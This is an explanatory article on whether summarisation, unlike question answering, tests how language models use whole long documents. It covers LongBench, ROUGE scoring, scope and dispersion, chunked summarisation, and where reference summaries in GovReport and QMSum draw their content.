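# Summarisation and question answering as tests of how language models use long documents

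## The two tasks and the claim that separates them

A long-document benchmark is a standard set of tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each test includes a long text, such as a report, a meeting transcript or a set of news articles. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out whether a model that can take in a long text also makes use of it. Many benchmarks combine question answering (QA) and summarisation, and the usual reason is that the two tasks need different amounts of the text. One passage is often enough to answer a question, while a summary of a report should draw on all of it. If so, a model's summaries should show something about its use of long texts that its answers do not.

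In an invented example, a government auditor publishes a 30-page report of about 9,000 words on a national bridge inspection programme. In an early chapter, the auditor finds that thousands of inspections are overdue. The next chapter traces the delays to a shortage of trained inspectors, and a later one describes faulty records that hide part of the backlog. The report ends with recommendations and a letter in which the agency rejects one of them.

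Someone could ask a model how many inspectors the agency employed in 2021. The answer, 214, appears in one sentence on page 14, so a model given only that page could find it. This is a local task, which means the answer depends on one short passage or a few. Someone could also ask for a one-page summary. A good summary has to mention the backlog, its cause, the faulty records and the agency's refusal, and no single page covers all of these. Summarising is therefore a global task, which a model cannot do well without material from across the whole input.

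### What a model accepts and what it uses

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page for developers, gives the rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. By that rule, the bridge report would be roughly 12,000 tokens.

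The context window is the longest input a model can take at once, counted in tokens. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to working memory and adds that the model's output has to fit in it too. Anthropic's newest models have windows of a million tokens, enough for about eighty bridge reports. The documentation also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, which developers call context rot.

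Some models' scores fall much more than others' as the text gets longer. In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, the model is given a large network of points with meaningless names and has to follow the links from one point to list all the points a given number of steps away. In results Anthropic published in June 2026, the score of its Claude Mythos 5 model fell from 91.1 out of 100 on the 256,000-token version to 79.4 on the million-token version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 73.7 to 45.4. *LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tasks on long texts, also reports that the older GPT-4.1, which accepts a million tokens, performs noticeably worse beyond 128,000.

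Part of the explanation may lie in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens of its input each time it produces a new one. Every input token $j$ receives a score $s_j$, and the model converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the token that carries the evidence has the score $s^*$, its share is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Each new token adds a term to the denominator, so if the scores stay fixed, the evidence's share shrinks as the input grows. It shrinks faster when the new tokens score higher. If the evidence contributes 1,000 to the denominator and a thousand unrelated tokens contribute 0.1 each, the evidence's share is 1,000 out of 1,100, or about 91%. Adding four tokens that each contribute 1,000, as much as the evidence does, reduces its share to 1,000 out of 5,100, or about 20%.

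Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models. Each input hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete a sentence with the code. With neutral filler around the statement, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had an accuracy of at least 0.96 at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With filler in the same format as the statement, its accuracy at the same lengths fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while input length explained at most 8%. Liu measured attention without altering it, so the result is a correlation, but it fits the formula. For the bridge report, it would mean that staffing figures for 2019 and 2020 do little harm,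 at least in short inputs, while a footnote with a revised figure for 2021 could do a lot.

Researchers still dispute whether length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse on longer inputs even when they can retrieve all the relevant information and nothing distracts them. The key experiment blocked the model's attention to the filler but kept the evidence the same distance from the question. Liu repeated it and also found a drop in performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the secret-code task, however, blocking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu concludes that the blocking itself harms performance because it creates gaps between positions that never occur in training. Length may still do some harm, since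 padding the exam questions with blank space to 4,096 tokens cut one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

The share of attention that goes to the right document does seem to become a bottleneck at much greater lengths. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports that this share collapses as a collection grows towards a million tokens, although individual parts of the attention mechanism still locate the right document more often than the model names it.

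These experiments mostly concern finding something specific. To write a summary, however, a model has to spread its attention among dozens of relevant passages. A model could find the number of inspectors and still leave the chapter on faulty records out of its summary. Benchmark designers wanted a second task because of that possibility.

### LongBench

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) write in *LongBench* that models can often solve QA tasks with local information, whereas summarisation demands "a more global understanding of the whole context". They make this claim when introducing their choice of summarisation datasets and offer no experiment to support it.

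LongBench is a benchmark in English and Chinese, with 4,750 test items from 21 datasets. The datasets fall into six categories: QA on a single document, QA on several documents, summarisation, few-shot learning (the prompt contains worked examples of the task), synthetic tasks such as counting the distinct paragraphs in a shuffled collection, and code completion. Every item has three parts: an input $I$, which is usually short, a long context $C$, and an answer $A$ that the model should produce. In a QA item, $I$ is the question and $C$ is the document.

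Three of the four summarisation datasets are in English. GovReport contains reports from two US government bodies, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service. QMSum contains meeting transcripts, and MultiNews contains groups of two to ten news articles on the same event. Each item comes with a human-written summary. The table gives the average context length in these datasets and in the English QA datasets, with token counts estimated at three-quarters of a word per token.

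| Dataset | Task | Average words | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Summarisation | 8,734 | 11,600 |
| QMSum | Summarisation, with a query | 10,614 | 14,200 |
| MultiNews | Summarisation | 2,113 | 2,800 |
| NarrativeQA | QA, one document | 18,409 | 24,500 |
| Qasper | QA, one document | 3,619 | 4,800 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | QA, one document | 4,559 | 6,100 |
| HotpotQA | QA, several documents | 9,151 | 12,200 |
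| 2WikiMultihopQA | QA, several documents | 4,887 | 6,500 |
| MuSiQue | QA, several documents | 11,214 | 15,000 |

The summarisation inputs are not longer than the QA inputs. NarrativeQA, a QA dataset, has the longest contexts in the table, and MultiNews, a summarisation dataset, has the shortest. If summarisation is the harder test of long-document use, the reason has to be how much of the text the model must use. All of these inputs are small by current standards. An average GovReport item fills a little over 1% of a million-token window.

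QMSum fits awkwardly with the other summarisation datasets. For GovReport and MultiNews, the input $I$ is empty and the prompt tells the model to write a one-page summary. Like a QA item, a QMSum item has a query, which the prompt tells the model to answer in one or more sentences. The result is a query-focused summary, which covers what the document says on one stated subject. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a later benchmark, labels summaries of a full text as needing the full context and query-focused summaries as needing only part of it.

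Researchers still rely on the distinction. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) draws 300 questions about whole documents from LongBench's summarisation data, on the grounds that they require global information. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) proposes saving memory by deleting part of what a model has stored about its input, and its tests include GovReport, QMSum and MultiNews as measures of the ability to synthesise long inputs. The claim matters here because if a model can score well on GovReport without the middle of the report, a method that deletes the middle will look harmless.

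### Giving a model less than the whole document

When a document does not fit the context window, or costs too much to process, developers have two common ways of shortening it.

The simpler one is truncation, which means cutting the input to a fixed length and discarding the rest. One of the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, Llama2-7B-chat-4k, had a window of about 4,000 tokens. When an input exceeded a model's limit of $M$ tokens, they kept the first $M/2$ and the last $M/2$ and dropped the middle, because the instructions and the question tend to be at the two ends of a prompt. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a model would receive the first 2,000 and the last 2,000 tokens of the bridge report, a third of the text. It would not see page 14, which contains the number of inspectors. It could still summarise the report from the introduction and the recommendations, and the summary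 might be fair.

Retrieval selects the passages most similar to a query and gives the model only those. Bai and colleagues split each document into chunks of 200 or 500 words. A second model converts the query and each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program ranks the chunks by how closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the query's. The language model then receives the query with the top seven short chunks or the top three long ones, at most 1,500 words. This suits a question about inspectors in 2021, since the sentence with the answer shares most of its vocabulary with the question. A request to summarise the report doesn't specify a subject, so there is little basis for ranking one chunk above another. Bai and colleagues report retrieval results for the QA datasets only.

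### How ROUGE scores a summary

A question about a number has one right answer, but a report has many acceptable summaries, so benchmark designers usually score a model's summary by its resemblance to a human-written one, the reference summary. The standard measure is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences the two summaries share. Lin introduced it in the 2004 paper *ROUGE* as a less laborious alternative to human judging. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the large summarisation contests of the time would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

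ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \; \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g_n)}{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \; \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}(g_n)}$$

ROUGE-N measures recall, the proportion of n-grams in the reference summary or summaries that also occur in the model's summary. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words.

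ROUGE-L, the score that LongBench uses for all its summarisation datasets, rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and a summary $Y$ of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

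$R$ is recall, and $P$ is precision, the proportion of the summary that matches the reference. $F$ combines them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of recall relative to precision. When $\beta = 1$, they count equally and $F$ is the F1 score.

Suppose the reference for the bridge report is "The agency missed inspection deadlines because it lacked trained staff", which has ten words. A model writes "The agency missed deadlines because staff lacked funding", which has eight. The longest common subsequence is "the agency missed deadlines because lacked", six words. ("Staff" could take the place of "lacked", but the two words come in opposite orders in the two sentences, so only one of them can count.) Then

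$$R = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60, \qquad P = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

For the same pair, ROUGE-1 is 0.70, because seven of the ten reference words occur in the summary, regardless of order. ROUGE-2 is 0.33, because three of the nine adjacent word pairs do. For summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each sentence of the reference with every sentence of the model's summary and pools the matching words.

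The model's sentence wrongly attributes the delays to money rather than to a lack of trained people, the cause given in the reference, yet it still earns two-thirds of the available score. ROUGE compares the sentence only with the reference, not with the report. So a summarisation score can show that a model used a whole document only if the reference contains material from throughout the document and the score drops noticeably when the model misses some of it. Calling the task summarisation guarantees neither, and Bai and colleagues themselves suspect that ROUGE-L is too insensitive to separate strong models from weak ones. It is therefore an open question whether a summarisation score reveals use of the whole input that a QA score does not.

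## The argument: how much of a document each task needs

Bai and colleagues contrast the two tasks in a single sentence. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues give a fuller argument in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024). They object that benchmark designers group tasks by input length alone, which treats finding one figure in a long financial report and summarising a book as the same kind of test. They propose describing a task by how much information it requires and how hard that information is to find.

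### Scope and dispersion

Scope is the minimum amount of information needed to do the task. Goldman and colleagues leave the unit open, so it could be tokens, sentences or table cells. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, and three things increase it. The information may be obscured, as when a reader is looking for the number of inspectors and the bridge report calls them "Grade 2 field personnel". It may be sparse, with a lot of irrelevant text between the relevant pieces. Or it may appear in only a few places, so a reader who misses one mention is unlikely to find another.

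Goldman and colleagues illustrate the two properties with four questions about Wikipedia's article on New York City. A question about the city's estimated population requires only one short, easily found snippet, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the article's syllables requires every word but no searching, so scope is large and dispersion is low. Saying whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires finding snippets in at least two parts of the article, which raises dispersion somewhat. "What makes the city a prominent place on the world stage?" has large scope and high dispersion, because the reasons are spread throughout the article and aren't labelled as reasons.

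They place existing tests in the same way. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one statement in a long text and asks for it, as Liu did with the secret code. These tests have low scope and low dispersion, as does most factual QA. Questions that take several steps have higher dispersion but still small scope. Query-focused summaries have a somewhat larger scope. Summaries of a full text have very high dispersion, because the model has to pick out the facts that most deserve a place in the summary from the text around them. The classification of the LongBench datasets is as follows.

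| | Small scope | Large scope |
|---|---|---|
| Low dispersion | NarrativeQA, Qasper, MultiFieldQA | QMSum, counting distinct paragraphs |
| High dispersion | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue | GovReport, MultiNews |

This supports what Bai and colleagues wrote, with QMSum again the awkward case, but the placements are opinions. Goldman and colleagues call them an illustration that involves "a good deal of subjective judgements", since they have defined neither property exactly. They also seem inconsistent about scope. Their classification puts GovReport under large scope, yet elsewhere they call even book summarisation limited in scope, because the datasets contain texts of at most 20,000 tokens. Later benchmark designers use the terms just as informally. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of searching legal documents, rates its task high on dispersion but not on scope, and treats one of the two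 as enough to make a task long-context.

### The smallest sufficient set

One way to make scope precise is to ask for the smallest part of the document from which a competent reader could do the task as well as from the whole. Treat the document $D$ as a set of sentences, and let $q(E)$ be the quality the reader achieves when given only the sentences in $E$. The smallest sufficient set is then

$$S^* = \arg\min_{E \subseteq D} |E| \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(E) \geq q(D)$$

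and the scope of the task, as a share of the input, is the number of words in $S^*$ divided by the number in $D$.

In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) took 50 random questions from each of two QA datasets and counted the sentences a person would need to answer them. In SQuAD, which has questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, one sentence was enough for 92% of the answerable questions. This is not very surprising, because the paragraphs average only five sentences. In TriviaQA, where documents average 488 sentences, one or two sentences were enough for 95% of the answerable questions. Two sentences are about 0.4% of a document of that length. The other sentences could even make a model less accurate. On a dataset of news articles, a model that received only the sentence with the answer had an F1 score of 75.5,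 against 63.8 for the same type of model with the full article.

A similar estimate for summaries can start from the averages that Huang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization*, give for GovReport, the dataset they created. A report has 9,409 words and its summary has 17.8 sentences. As an illustration, suppose that a sentence in a report has 25 words, that a question needs one such sentence, and that each sentence of the summary needs one too. Then

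$$\text{question: } \frac{25}{9{,}409} \approx 0.3\%, \qquad \text{summary: } \frac{17.8 \times 25}{9{,}409} = \frac{445}{9{,}409} \approx 5\%$$

These figures are estimates. If each summary sentence condensed three source sentences, the second figure would be about 14%. Still, the summary needs many times more evidence than the answer, and in both cases the evidence is a small part of the report. All 445 words would fit three times into the 1,500 words that Bai and colleagues allowed in their retrieval experiments.

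So the argument for summarisation can't be that a summary uses up most of the document. It has to be about how a model finds the right 5%. If someone hands the model the 18 best sentences, it can write the summary and ignore the rest. To choose those sentences itself, it has to know that nothing in the other 95% deserves a place more. Suppose the auditor adds a sentence to the last chapter of the bridge report, saying that a bridge with an overdue inspection has collapsed. The agency still employed 214 inspectors in 2021, but every good summary of the report now has to change. (An added footnote could change the answer about inspectors too, but only if it concerned inspectors, and then a search for inspectors would probably find it.)

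A task doesn't necessarily require long-range reading just because the document is long. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest context a language model needs to predict the next token. They used texts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens from GovReport, QMSum and a collection of book chapters, and kept the cases in which a model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full text. They then gave the model only the last 32 tokens and lengthened the extract until the prediction was right again. In 75 to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens, or a few sentences, were enough. Because the model was predicting the document's own wording, this result doesn't show how much of the document a summary needs.

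Under this definition, how much of a document a task needs depends on what counts as doing it "as well". In the same experiments, Vakilian and colleagues also required the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens to stay within a strict limit of those it gave with the full text, and many more cases then needed a large part of the input. A few pages might be enough for a summary with the same score, but a summary with the same content might need most of the report.

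### Coverage, comparison and integration

Summarising a document places three separate demands on a model, which people who call the task global tend not to distinguish. The simplest is coverage, which means including material from many places in the document. In the bridge report, the backlog, the staff shortage, the faulty records and the agency's refusal are all in different chapters. Coverage alone doesn't take much skill, since a program could achieve it by copying the first sentence of every chapter.

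Comparison means ranking what the document contains, so that the summary includes what matters most. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, gives a formula for this. Divide the document into pieces of information. Let $d_i$ be the share of the document that piece $i$ accounts for, and $k_i$ its share of what the reader already knows. From a few simple requirements, for instance that of two equally prominent pieces the less familiar one should count for more, Peyrard derives the weight

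$$w_i = \frac{1}{C} \cdot \frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}}, \qquad C = \sum_j \frac{d_j^{\alpha}}{k_j^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much prominence and novelty count. The table applies the formula to invented figures for the bridge report, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The first reader is equally familiar with all four subjects. For the second, the backlog makes up 70% of prior knowledge and the other subjects 10% each.

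| Content | Share of the report | Weight for the first reader | Weight for the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 40% | 40% | 9% |
| Staff shortage | 30% | 30% | 46% |
| Faulty records | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Agency's refusal | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Each $d_i$ is a share of the whole report, and $C$ adds up everything in it, so a passage's weight can't be calculated until the rest has been taken into account. If a model stopped after the chapters on the backlog and the staff shortage, it would give them weights of 57% and 43% for the first reader, with no sign that both figures were too high. The formula is crude if $d_i$ simply counts words, since the agency's refusal may be the most newsworthy thing in the report and takes up only one letter. But any better measure of prominence would still depend on the whole report. The formula also helps to explain why one report can have many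 good summaries, because when many pieces have similar weights, different selections of them can be about equally good.

Integration means stating something that no single passage supports. One chapter of the bridge report gives the number of overdue inspections, and another describes records that hide part of the backlog. Together they imply that the agency doesn't know how far behind it is. That may be the most useful sentence in the summary, even if the auditor never wrote it. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) give the example of a summary of twenty film reviews, which should reflect the critics' average opinion even though no single review contains it. The models they tested did this only partly.

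Summarisation datasets can differ widely in how much integration and comparison they require. A summariser may have nothing to integrate if a report states its main findings outright, and has little to compare if the summary has room for all of them.

### What to search for

Retrieval works for the question about inspectors because the question contains words to search for, unlike the instruction "summarise this report". In Peyrard's formula, a query lowers $k_i$ for related pieces of information, as if the reader knew nothing about them, which raises their weight. If the query is narrow enough, one sentence has nearly all the weight and the model can ignore the others.

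*From Local to Global* (2024) describes ordinary retrieval as answering a query using only the records closest to it in meaning. If the query is "summarise this report", the closest record is probably a sentence such as "This report examines the inspection programme", which contains no findings.

Whether the request is grammatically a question makes no difference. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives "What are the main themes in the dataset?" as an example of a request that retrieval handles badly. Like "summarise this", it doesn't name any of the themes. But a request for a summary can name its subject. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a benchmark for summarising one aspect of a book at a time, has retrieval systems search with "Generate a summary of the … in this story", filling in the aspect. The queries in QMSum also name a subject to search for, which fits the low dispersion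 that Goldman and colleagues assign to the dataset, although a system may still need a lot of material to answer them.

### Questions that need the whole document

The most obvious objection is that plenty of questions are global. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives a more natural example than counting syllables: "Which domain has the highest average years of experience?" To answer, a system must go through every document in a collection, note the domain and the years, and compare the averages for each domain. If a retriever returned only the ten closest documents, the system could average only the figures in those ten.

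Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, sort tasks by how fast the amount of material a model needs grows with the length of the input. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, that amount stays constant because there is only one needle to find. In OOLONG, which asks the model to classify the entries in a long list and combine the results, the amount grows in proportion to the list. They also wrote a version that requires the model to consider nearly every pair of entries. A list of $n$ entries has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 entries make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 on OOLONG with inputs of 131,000 tokens, and 0.1 on the pairs version with inputs of only 32,000.

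Measured by the smallest sufficient set, these questions need nearly all of their input, while a GovReport summary needs perhaps 5%. Summarisation doesn't fit neatly into Zhang and colleagues' scheme. If the summary has to be one page, the evidence for it stays about the same size as the report gets longer, but the number of passages to choose from grows. At 25 words a sentence, an average GovReport document has about 376 sentences, from which the summariser picks 18. In a report twice as long, it would pick 18 from about 750.

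Bai and colleagues wrote only that models can *often* solve QA with local information, and the counts by Min and colleagues support this for the datasets they examined. The multi-step questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue are also consistent with the claim, since a model needs only a few passages to answer them. So the claim is reasonable for the QA datasets in LongBench but wrong for QA in general. A benchmark designer who wants to test use of the whole input has to consider how much of it each item requires, whatever the task is called. *LongBench Pro* accordingly labels context requirements separately from its task categories.

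### Summarising in pieces

The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system can summarise a document without reading it as a whole, by summarising pieces and combining the results. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures for books that don't fit a model's context window. Both first cut a document of length $L$ into $n = \lceil L/C \rceil$ chunks $c_1, \dots, c_n$ of length $C$, which is smaller than the window $W$.

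In hierarchical merging, the model first summarises every chunk separately. It then merges neighbouring summaries into longer-range ones, level by level, until a single summary is left:

$$s_i^{(0)} = \text{Summarise}(c_i), \qquad s_j^{(l+1)} = \text{Merge}\left(s_a^{(l)}, \dots, s_b^{(l)} \,\middle|\, s_{j-1}^{(l+1)}\right)$$

Here $s_a$ to $s_b$ are as many consecutive summaries as fit in the window while leaving room for the output. The term after the bar is the previous summary at the same level, if there is one, which the model receives as background.

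In incremental updating, the model reads the chunks in order and revises one running summary $g$:

$$g_1 = \text{Summarise}(c_1), \qquad g_i = \text{Update}(g_{i-1}, c_i) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, n$$

Whenever $g_i$ exceeds a maximum length $G$, the model replaces it with $\text{Compress}(g_i)$ before going on. The final summary is $g_n$. Chang and colleagues needed the separate compression step because the models kept adding material and seldom removed any.

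Splitting the bridge report into chunks of 2,048 tokens gives six chunks. If each chunk's summary is 300 tokens long, the merging step reads only 1,800 tokens. A model with a 4,000-token window, like the Llama model in LongBench, could therefore summarise the whole report, although it would read the chapters on the backlog and faulty records together only in shortened form. If that summary is as good as one from a model that read the whole report at once, then a good summary does not prove long-range reading.

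Part of the answer is that a good summary would still be evidence that the system had used all parts of the report. Both procedures process every chunk, and if they skipped the one with the agency's letter, the refusal would be missing from the summary.

Comparison and integration are more doubtful, because each procedure has to discard material before it is clear what will matter. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises a late chunk without seeing the earlier ones. Incremental updating supplies the earlier context but relies on the assumption that some early details can safely be forgotten, as Zhang and colleagues point out about running summaries in general. Suppose the first chapter of the bridge report mentions in passing that inspectors still fill in paper forms, and a much later chapter traces the faulty records to those forms. Nothing in the first chunk shows that the detail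 is important, so the summary has probably dropped it by the time it matters. Ou and Lapata (2025) add in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify a model's invented claims.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to separate these losses. They define the fidelity of a chunked system as its score divided by the score of an ideal answer, and split it into three factors:

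$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{merging}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The first factor, $\rho_{\text{task}}$, is the share of the ideal score that a perfect merging step could reach from perfect notes on each chunk, given a limit on what the notes may contain. The second factor accounts for mistakes in merging and the third for mistakes in the notes, so only $\rho_{\text{task}}$ describes the task. If it is close to 1 for summarisation, a summary doesn't require a model to relate distant passages directly, and any advantage of reading the whole report at once must come from avoiding the other two kinds of mistake.

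Whether the merger gets the right answer depends heavily on what the notes contain. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If the model notes only the smallest number in each chunk, the merger will get the wrong answer whenever the two smallest numbers are in the same chunk. If it notes the two smallest in each, the merger can always get it right. By the same logic, notes that kept the 18 strongest candidates from every chunk would be enough for an 18-sentence summary, since no chunk could supply more than 18. But the model can't judge the importance of the paper forms from their chunk alone, as it can the size of a number.

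Xu and colleagues could not observe $\rho_{\text{task}}$ directly, so they inferred it from how scores changed with chunk size. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, chunking did little harm to summarisation, but performance stayed poor on a task in which the model had to name a masked character from the dialogue of a long script. This supports the objection, because naming the character took only one word yet depended more on connections across the text than summarising did. However, Xu and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE, which would barely fall if a summary lost a connection between two chapters but the rest of its wording matched the reference.

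## Where the content of the summaries lies in GovReport, QMSum and MultiNews

A model needs the whole document to match a reference summary only if the summary's writer needed it too. Policy analysts wrote the GovReport summaries, students annotating meetings wrote those in QMSum, and editors of a news site wrote those in MultiNews. These groups work in different ways, so the datasets need separate treatment. For each one, researchers have traced the words or facts of the summaries back to the input. GovReport is the closest of the three to a global task. Most QMSum summaries cover only part of a meeting, and a MultiNews summary can often be written from little more than one article.

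### GovReport

Huang and colleagues collected 19,466 reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for members of Congress, published 12,228 of them, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) published the other 7,238. Experts wrote the summaries, which average 553 words. The GAO reports were PDF files, and converting them to text often went wrong, so Huang and colleagues discarded reports with signs of failure, such as empty sections or only one section. The remaining GAO reports have 6.9 sections on average, and the CRS reports have 4.6.

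GAO summaries often follow a fixed plan: why the GAO did the study, what it found and what it recommends. Nearly all of them contain the first two parts, but only 29% contain recommendations. Recommendations often come late in a report, so a summary that includes them often needs material from there. The plan doesn't show whether the other 71% need late material. *MMLongBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, still lists the same three subjects in its instructions for grading GovReport summaries.

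To find out where the content of the summaries comes from, Huang and colleagues looked for their bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, in the reports. They cut each report into ten equal parts and counted how many different summary bigrams had appeared by the end of each part. If $B(S)$ is the set of bigrams in the summary and $B(D_{1 \dots j})$ the set in the first $j$ tenths of the report, the count is

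$$N_j = \left| B(S) \cap B(D_{1 \dots j}) \right|$$

In GovReport, more than 18% of the new summary bigrams appeared in the second half of the source document, compared with only about 10% in arXiv (scientific papers) and BigPatent (patents). Huang and colleagues conclude that key information is spread throughout GovReport documents.

The comparison suggests that a model that stopped halfway would miss more in GovReport than in the other two datasets. The 18% itself is harder to interpret. It implies that most of the traceable wording has appeared by the midpoint, which makes the second half look almost dispensable. But the count includes only first appearances, and these tend to come early even if the content is perfectly even. If a bigram occurs $k$ times at random places in a report, the probability that it first appears in the second half is

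$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

because all $k$ occurrences have to fall there. That is 50% for a bigram that occurs once, 25% for two occurrences and 12.5% for three. A figure of 18% is about what one would expect if each summary bigram occurred two or three times, with no concentration at the start.

Whether a model needs the later appearances of a phrase depends on how much the first one tells the reader. In the bridge report, the phrase "overdue inspections" would probably appear in the introduction and again in the chapter that gives the numbers. A model can do without the chapter if the introduction states the finding in full, but not if it only announces the subject, and the bigram count is the same in both cases.

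Bigrams are also a crude measure of facts. A pair such as "of the" will appear on the first page whatever the summary is about, while the size of the backlog, perhaps the most important fact in the summary, contributes only two or three bigrams. It is unclear what the 18% is a share of. In Huang and colleagues' graph, the axis for the proportion of summary bigrams found stops at 60%, which suggests that at least 40% of them don't occur in the report. If the 18% is a share of all summary bigrams, it amounts to at least 30% of those that do occur in the report.

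Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization*, used a measure they call uniformity. They extracted the top 20 keywords from each reference summary and recorded which tenths of the document contained them. If $p_j$ is the share of keyword positions in tenth $j$, the normalised entropy is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln 10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score is 1 if the keywords are equally common in all ten parts and 0 if they are all in one part. GovReport scored 0.932, the highest of the ten datasets in the survey. BigPatent scored 0.922, arXiv scored 0.894, and CNN/DM, a collection of short news articles, scored 0.856.

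These scores look closer to perfect evenness than they are. A document would score about 0.93 if 30% of the keyword positions were in its first tenth and the rest were evenly distributed. For a score of 0.856, the first tenth would need about 41%. GovReport could therefore lean quite heavily towards the opening and still come first. (Short articles also have fewer keyword positions to distribute over ten parts, which lowers their scores by chance.)

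BigPatent resembles arXiv on the measure of first appearances but is close to GovReport on uniformity. A likely explanation is that a patent introduces its main terms early and then keeps repeating them. First appearances are more relevant for a model that reads only the beginning, although they don't show whether the beginning contains enough detail.

The summarisation program in *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) selects sentences by their role in the overall structure of a text's meaning, without using their position. In GovReport, it took 28% of its sentences from the first tenth of the document, 52% from the next seven tenths and 20% from the last fifth. The first tenth supplied almost three times its proportional share, and the last fifth supplied exactly its share. Because a program selected these sentences, the figures don't show what the experts used, but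 they do suggest that a GovReport document has an unusually rich opening and useful material all the way to the end.

The summaries also reuse much of the reports' wording. Koh and colleagues found that 94% of the words in a GovReport summary belong to fragments that also occur in the report. Huang and colleagues measured density, the average length of the copied fragment to which a summary word belongs. GovReport's density was 7.3 words, the highest of the five long-document datasets they compared. Some summaries appear word for word in their reports. *SCROLLS* (2022), a benchmark of seven long-text datasets, excludes these and other GovReport items, 64 in total.

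When the expert's sentences closely follow the report's own, summarising the report probably requires little integration of information, and the main difficulty is choosing the right passages from several sections. But an expert can combine two copied fragments into a new claim, so the measures of copying don't rule out integration.

### QMSum

In QMSum, the people who wrote the summaries also marked the passages they were summarising, so there is less need to infer where the content came from. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2021) observed in *QMSum* that one short summary can hardly cover a long meeting on many subjects, and that different people want to know different things about it. They therefore paired each summary with a query, producing 1,808 pairs for 232 meetings.

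Of the meetings in QMSum, 137 are about the design of a new television remote control, 59 are weekly research meetings at an institute in Berkeley, and 36 are committee meetings of the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. An average meeting has 9,070 words and 557 turns, where a turn is one speaker's uninterrupted contribution. The average summary has 70 words.

Twelve annotators prepared the data in three steps. First, they listed the main topics of each meeting and marked every stretch of the transcript that dealt with each one. Then they wrote queries using a list of templates. Finally, they wrote a summary in reply to each query and marked the turns relevant to it.

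QMSum has two types of query. A general query concerns the whole meeting, for instance "Summarize the whole meeting" or "What was the purpose of the meeting?" A specific query concerns one topic, such as what the group said about prioritising the remote control's features, or why one participant disagreed with another. For each meeting, annotators wrote one or two general queries, then chose two to four main topics and wrote roughly three specific queries on each.

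Zhong and colleagues wanted the task to be summarisation rather than QA, so they told annotators to write queries whose relevant text was longer than 10 turns or 200 words. This rules out questions like the one about the number of inspectors, but the minimum is low. In an average meeting, 10 turns are 1.8% of the turns and 200 words are 2.2% of the words, so a query can satisfy the rule even if about 98% of the meeting is irrelevant to it.

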